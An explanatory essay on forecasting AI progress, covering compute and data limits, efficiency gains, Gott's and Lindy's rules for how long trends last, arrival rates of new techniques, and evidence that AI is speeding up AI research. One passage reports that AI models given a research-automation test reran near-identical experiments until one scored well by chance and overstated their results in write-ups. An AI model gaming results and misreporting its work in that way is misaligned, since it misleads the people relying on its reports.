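An estimate of available capital, unlike a geologist's estimate of the oil in the ground, depends on the growth it is supposed to limit, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Epoch reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch thinks that once the leading companies have used up the market, compute can keep growing fourfold a year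 only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop if that doesn't happen.

### Human-written text

The stock of human-written text is the closest counterpart to Hubbert's recoverable total. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the usable public stock is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected that, if trends continued, developers would use all of it in a single training run between 2026 and 2032.

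A stock of text can be converted into a limit on pretraining compute. Training takes about 6 operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hoffmann and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a fixed compute budget works best with about 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens, the model therefore has D/20 parameters, and the compute C is

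C = 6 · (D/20) · D = 0.3 · D²

| Stock of text (tokens) | Pretraining compute | Compared with Grok 4 | Date reached at 5-fold growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 times | August 2026 |
| 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 54 times | early 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | 3 × 10²⁹ | 600 times | mid-2029 |

Because D is squared, a tenfold range in the stock of text becomes a hundredfold range in compute, yet the dates differ by only about three years. These dates are rough, partly because some of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning. The growth rate of datasets implies a similar spread. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that language-model datasets double about every eight months, so a tenfold larger stock would last about 27 months longer.

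Unlike oil, text can be used more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that reusing the same text for up to four passes worked almost as well as having new text, and the 300-trillion estimate already allows for some reuse. Developers can also buy private text, train on images and video, or have models write new material. Computers can generate many of the checkable problems used in reinforcement learning. The stock of human text may therefore limit pretraining without limiting the growth that comes from reasoning, much as the oil left in conventional fields did not limit production from shale.

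Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the closest thing to a geologists' estimate for compute as a whole. It examined electricity, chip production, data and the delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chips. The estimate can't be used as K in a logistic curve, because it describes what the industry could build by one date. The same method would give a higher figure for 2035, because companies would have five more years to build power plants and chip factories.

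### Compute trends made of several curves

The history of computer chips shows that a long trend can contain many shorter ones. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one to two years, looks like a steady exponential over several decades. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) studied transistors per unit of area instead, which separates the effect of smaller transistors from that of larger chips. They fitted successive logistic curves to Intel processors from 1959 to 2013 and found six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three.

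A tenfold rise in six years means doubling every 1.8 years. A forecaster who fitted a single curve during one of the pauses would have found a convincing ceiling, but the next wave would have raised density another tenfold. Each wave starts from the density the last one reached, so six tenfold waves make a millionfold increase. Six logistic curves need up to 18 parameters, so a close fit is not strong evidence that exactly six separate processes were at work.

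*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides the history of AI training compute into three eras, using estimates for 123 notable models. Until about 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. After that, with the rise of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), it doubled about every six months. In late 2015, companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and the compute used for these larger models doubled about every 10 months.

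The change around 2010 happened mostly because researchers stopped relying only on chips becoming cheaper and began spending far more money and using many chips at once. A curve fitted to compute from the 1990s and 2000s would not have predicted that growth.

The trend for the largest models soon proved too slow as well. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. If compute had doubled every 10 months from there, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the time of Grok 4, less than a twentieth of what Grok 4 used. Epoch later estimated that the training compute of leading language models had doubled about every five months since 2020. Dating an era by the arrival of a new group of models was therefore more reliable than forecasting how fast that group would grow.

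### Compute used while answering

A new technique can also change which data series a forecaster should follow. Until 2024, training compute was a reasonable measure of the computation behind a leading model's performance. But it leaves out the computation that reasoning models do each time they answer.

Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 500 tokens, and 10¹⁶ if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. If people asked it a billion questions a day, it would use as much compute as Grok 4's training did in about 14 years with short answers, or in 50 days with long reasoning. The model's own training compute is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of training compute would miss the hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions.

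The number of chips sold does not fully measure this capacity either. Li estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This is partly because a chip producing text must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so its speed often depends more on memory and the links between chips than on arithmetic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that new chips can improve much more at running models than their arithmetic speed suggests.

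Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, companies will have to ration long answers, raise prices or run their models more efficiently. A forecaster who switched from training compute to total chip capacity would include the compute used for both training and running models, but the total does not show how companies divide capacity between the two.

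### Efficiency and what a unit of compute buys

Even a correct forecast of compute leaves open how capable the models will be, because the same amount of compute achieves more each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in compute each year, and it multiplies the growth in physical compute:

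| Growth in physical compute per year | Growth including efficiency |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 14-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 7-fold |
| none | 2.8-fold |

A ceiling on training compute would therefore slow this combined measure without stopping it. But the last row is probably too optimistic, because researchers test new methods by training models, so a shortage of compute for experiments could slow efficiency gains too.

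The cost of running a model falls even faster. Epoch finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and in September 2026 it put the typical fall at about 13-fold. *The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026) reports that this is faster than the declines for computing power, DNA sequencing and lithium batteries. These figures measure price, so they also reflect cheaper chips and changes in profit margins. The range from 9 to 900 is too wide for anyone to convert a ceiling in H100-equivalents into a ceiling on what models will be able to do.

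Growth in compute and growth in capability have diverged in recent years. Growth in chip sales slowed from sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024, while scores on Epoch's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and above the trend for reasoning models, although Bogaart and colleagues stress that this is a single data point. A delay may explain some of the divergence, since developers train models on chips bought over several years and the 2023 surge was still adding to their capacity in 2024 and 2025. But a forecaster who correctly predicted in 2023 that growth in chip sales would slow, and expected progress in capability to slow too, would have been wrong about capability, which sped up.

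## Forecasting whether another curve will start

A forecaster needs information from outside the fitted curve to account for techniques that have not yet affected the data. If almost none is available, the forecaster can use only the age of the trend.

### A rule based on age alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests Lindy's law as a default for trends that nobody understands, which means expecting them to last about as long again as they already have. Counting from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old in May 2026, and Alexander puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22%.

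The physicist J. Richard Gott published the formula behind this figure in 1993. Suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is t years old will last at least s more years if that share is no more than t/(t + s), so

P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, the chance of surviving two more years is 7/9, so the chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%. With s = 7, the chance of surviving is one half, so the median remaining life is seven years. The 95% interval for the remaining life is very wide, from nine weeks to 273 years.

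Alexander calls seven years the average remaining life, but under this formula the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, instead sets the mean remaining life equal to the age, which makes the chance of surviving another s years (t/(t + s))². Although the two definitions sound similar, the second gives a seven-year trend a 40% chance of ending within two years, nearly twice the chance under the first, and a median remaining life of only 2.9 years.

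A more basic problem is that Gott's argument assumes we are observing at a random moment. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the argument works for something picked without knowing its age. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on what the forecaster already believed about how long such things last. Gott's formula follows only if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T², meaning that no particular length of time is typical.

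Caves tested Gott's rule on dogs, which have a typical lifespan. Under the rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its current age. In 1999 Caves offered Gott a bet on each of six dogs more than ten years old. Caves would bet that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

At its recent growth rate, investment in AI would reach 5% of world output in roughly three years, which is a reason to expect some change in the growth of compute within a few years, however old the trend is. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than using the rule, and mainly uses the rule to shift the burden of proof. He thinks people who say AI will never reach some level should either present a model of why it will stop or explain why they reject the default. That seems fair, although with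 a 22% chance of a change within two years, the trend is far from certain to continue.

### Choosing the starting date

The result also depends on when the clock starts. The table applies Gott's formula in May 2026 to five possible starting dates.

| Clock starts with | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, the network design behind most language models, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
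| The years of rapid scaling, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The first reasoning model, September 2024 | just over 20 months | 54% |
| The faster progress that METR later found at Anthropic, October 2025 | 7 months | 77% |

Alexander's wording supports counting from one of the later dates, September 2024. The post says that the median wait before a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change, and Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted unseen scores better than a single line did. Counting from September 2024 raises the forecast from 22% to 54%.

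The 54% chance of a change in shape includes both a plateau and the start of another curve, so it is not the chance that AI stops improving. If METR is right about Anthropic, the trend that began in September 2024 sped up there after 13 months.

The right starting date depends on which trend is being forecast. The steep rise since 2024 could end while the slower improvement since 2010 continues. The forecaster should first define what would count as an end, then use the date when that trend began. Anyone who picks the date after seeing the results can get almost any answer from 11% to 77%.

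### Birth rates, solar power and air speed

Alexander gives two examples, besides the Wharton fit, of forecasters who expected a trend to flatten too soon. The United Nations repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates would slow, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. The *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency, kept predicting that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing.

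These examples show that experts can make the same mistake for many years in a row. They do not show how often predicted plateaus fail to occur, because Alexander chose them for a list of bad forecasts.

The air speed record is a better guide to second curves. Alexander counts three or four generations of aircraft engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Engineers improved each type until it neared its limits, then moved to the next. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company had enough reason to pay for a successor.

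That record was set in 1976, after speeds had risen for about 70 years. Gott's formula would have given the trend only a 3% chance of ending within two years. One unlikely outcome doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but an economist who had asked who would buy a faster aircraft could have made a much better forecast than one who knew only how old the trend was.

### New techniques as random arrivals

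When a forecaster knows how often something tends to happen, the time since it last happened matters less. Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that won the World Series in 2005. In 1996 they had not won it for 79 years, so Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of 30 teams had an equal chance every year, their chance would have been 26%.

New AI techniques can be treated in a similar way. If they arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in the next s years is

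P = 1 − exp(−λs)

The arrival model gives the same probabilities as Gott's duration rule when a forecaster knows nothing about the arrival rate λ except the current wait. If the forecaster considers every value of λ equally plausible and then sees t years pass without an arrival, the chance of s more years without one is exactly t/(t + s), as in Gott's rule.

To estimate λ, a forecaster needs a list of past arrivals. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* names six landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024.

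Here is an example with invented probabilities. METR's latest time horizon is about 40 hours, and a forecaster wants to know the chance that it passes 1,000 hours by the end of 2029. The forecaster thinks present techniques are close to their ceiling and gives them only a 10% chance of getting there. If another curve starts by the end of 2028, which leaves it at least a year to take effect, the chance is 70%. With q as the chance of such a start, the overall forecast is

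0.10 · (1 − q) + 0.70 · q

The next table estimates q from different parts of the same list, counting up to the end of 2026.

| Landmarks counted | Arrivals per year | Chance of another within two years (q) | Chance of passing 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, since 1950 | 0.08 | 14% | 19% |
| Reasoning only, since 2019 | 0.13 | 22% | 23% |
| Four, since 2010 | 0.24 | 38% | 33% |
| Two, since 2022 | 0.40 | 55% | 43% |

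The present curve alone would have given a forecast of 10%. All four versions that allow for new techniques raise it, but how much they raise it depends on which landmarks count.

Even if the list of landmarks is right, the rate is uncertain. Four arrivals in 17 years give a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.6 a year, which puts q between 12% and 70%. Starting the count in the year deep learning arrived also biases the estimated rate upwards. Leaving out deep learning gives three arrivals in the 17 years and lowers q from 38% to 30%.

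Hindsight makes the list even less reliable. It contains techniques that turned out to matter, and a forecaster at the time could not have separated them from the many that did not. Their dates are also partly a matter of choice, because people may use a technique for years before it has much effect, as happened with written reasoning and hydraulic fracturing. A forecast needs the date when a technique starts to affect the measure, and people usually learn that date afterwards.

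New techniques may also not arrive at a constant rate. They should become rarer if the easiest ideas are found first, but more researchers are now looking for them. Alexander thinks that these effects have roughly cancelled out in other fields and that the growth in AI research will make new techniques come faster. Companies may also search harder once an old technique stops working. Alexander expects them to try the alternatives they already have and to resume progress after a few months of confusion. If so, another curve is most likely to start just when the present one flattens, and a model that treats the two as independent would underestimate the chance of a new curve at that point. But progress in air speed stopped when nobody wanted to pay for the next step, so a new curve is not guaranteed.

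Alexander also uses the duration rule to estimate the wait. Nine years after the transformer, the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for something equally important, and a 25% chance that it arrives within three. An arrival rate of one every nine years gives a 28% chance within three years, so the two methods nearly agree over short periods.

### AI that does AI research

A forecast based only on when past techniques arrived leaves out what developers are working on now. The most discussed candidate for the next curve is AI that does AI research. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a possible feedback loop in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. It also says there are reasons progress could slow down.

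This candidate was no secret. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what would follow if AI took over all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their central quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (This r is not the growth rate of a logistic curve.) In the simplest version of such a model, twice as efficient software does research twice as fast, and each doubling takes

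2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2, every doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. With r = 1 the pace is constant, and with r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Progress then slows down, but unlike a logistic curve it has no ceiling.

Eth and Davidson concluded that r is probably above 1, because software has been improving faster than the number of researchers has grown. The main doubt is whether r would stay above 1 with a fixed supply of chips, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year. Training a new model can also take months, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Eth and Davidson accept that both obstacles would slow progress, but think that more efficient experiments and training runs could get around them.

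METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic contains the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to matter. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR's overall estimate is that the pace has doubled, but its researchers would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

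In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The scenario reaches this speed-up five months later. Less than three months before the update, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

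If METR is right, the help that researchers get from AI must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes through the steps:

1. Overall progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. The growth of compute did not speed up, so methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
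3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the necessary increase to perhaps ten times.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and Lifland and colleagues think such self-reports may be too optimistic. The third step also implies that progress would gradually slow from its new pace unless AI's help kept growing.

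A few weeks before METR's report, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam thinks that ideas in the field are getting harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. Naam also found no signs of runaway acceleration.

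METR's result weakens Naam's case but doesn't overturn it, because AI can speed up research a great deal without the loop sustaining itself. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement 40% as large. The gains add up to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.7 times the original improvement, and then stop. The loop would sustain itself only if each improvement led to another at least as large. A speed-up of 1.7 could be the start of a runaway process or most of what the loop will ever add. Growth over the next year would help show which. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

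AI did poorly on a direct test of invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models also failed to match the method, even though they apparently remembered the paper.

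The two findings are compatible because METR studied a company where people choose the research questions and AI does much of the work, while Owen and Bye left the whole project to the AI and tested only one invention. According to Chan and Huamani, METR itself says AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers see signs this could change soon.

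If AI doubled the rate at which researchers find landmark techniques, the chance of another within two years under the arrival model would rise from 38% to 61%, based on the four arrivals since 2010. If AI mostly helps people improve existing techniques, the present curve would rise faster and the arrival rate might barely change. The evidence so far fits the second possibility better.

Outsiders may also learn late that a new curve has started. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR published the review in November and thought Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration.

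### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts made before and after the arrival of reasoning models can be compared. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that asked people to predict the best AI score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 24% while the survey was still open, a year before the forecast date. That was already higher than the median forecast from people who had answered before the result. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

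Once the new trend was visible, forecasters did quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most of the other medians were close, but on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low.

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, by a small margin.

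Many of the forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Most panelists expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 6 hours, which still looked about right in October. Todd also expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best model had scored 94% by September 2026.

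The forecasts were furthest off on famous mathematics problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd's explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge when it was unclear whether a second curve had started, but the forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued. Cotra did better by giving a wide range. In January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. METR's November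 figure was about 40 hours.

Some forecasts were accurate or too aggressive. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised that figure to 75%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier forecasting tournament had underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated growth in compute.

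*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that by spring 2026 the panel expected more from AI than it had nine months earlier. It would be risky to also scale up every new forecast by the size of past misses. Most of the misses on test scores, time horizons and mathematics happened because progress sped up after 2024 and stayed fast, so they are closer to one independent observation than to a dozen. A forecaster who corrects for them is assuming that the next surprise will also be a speed-up.
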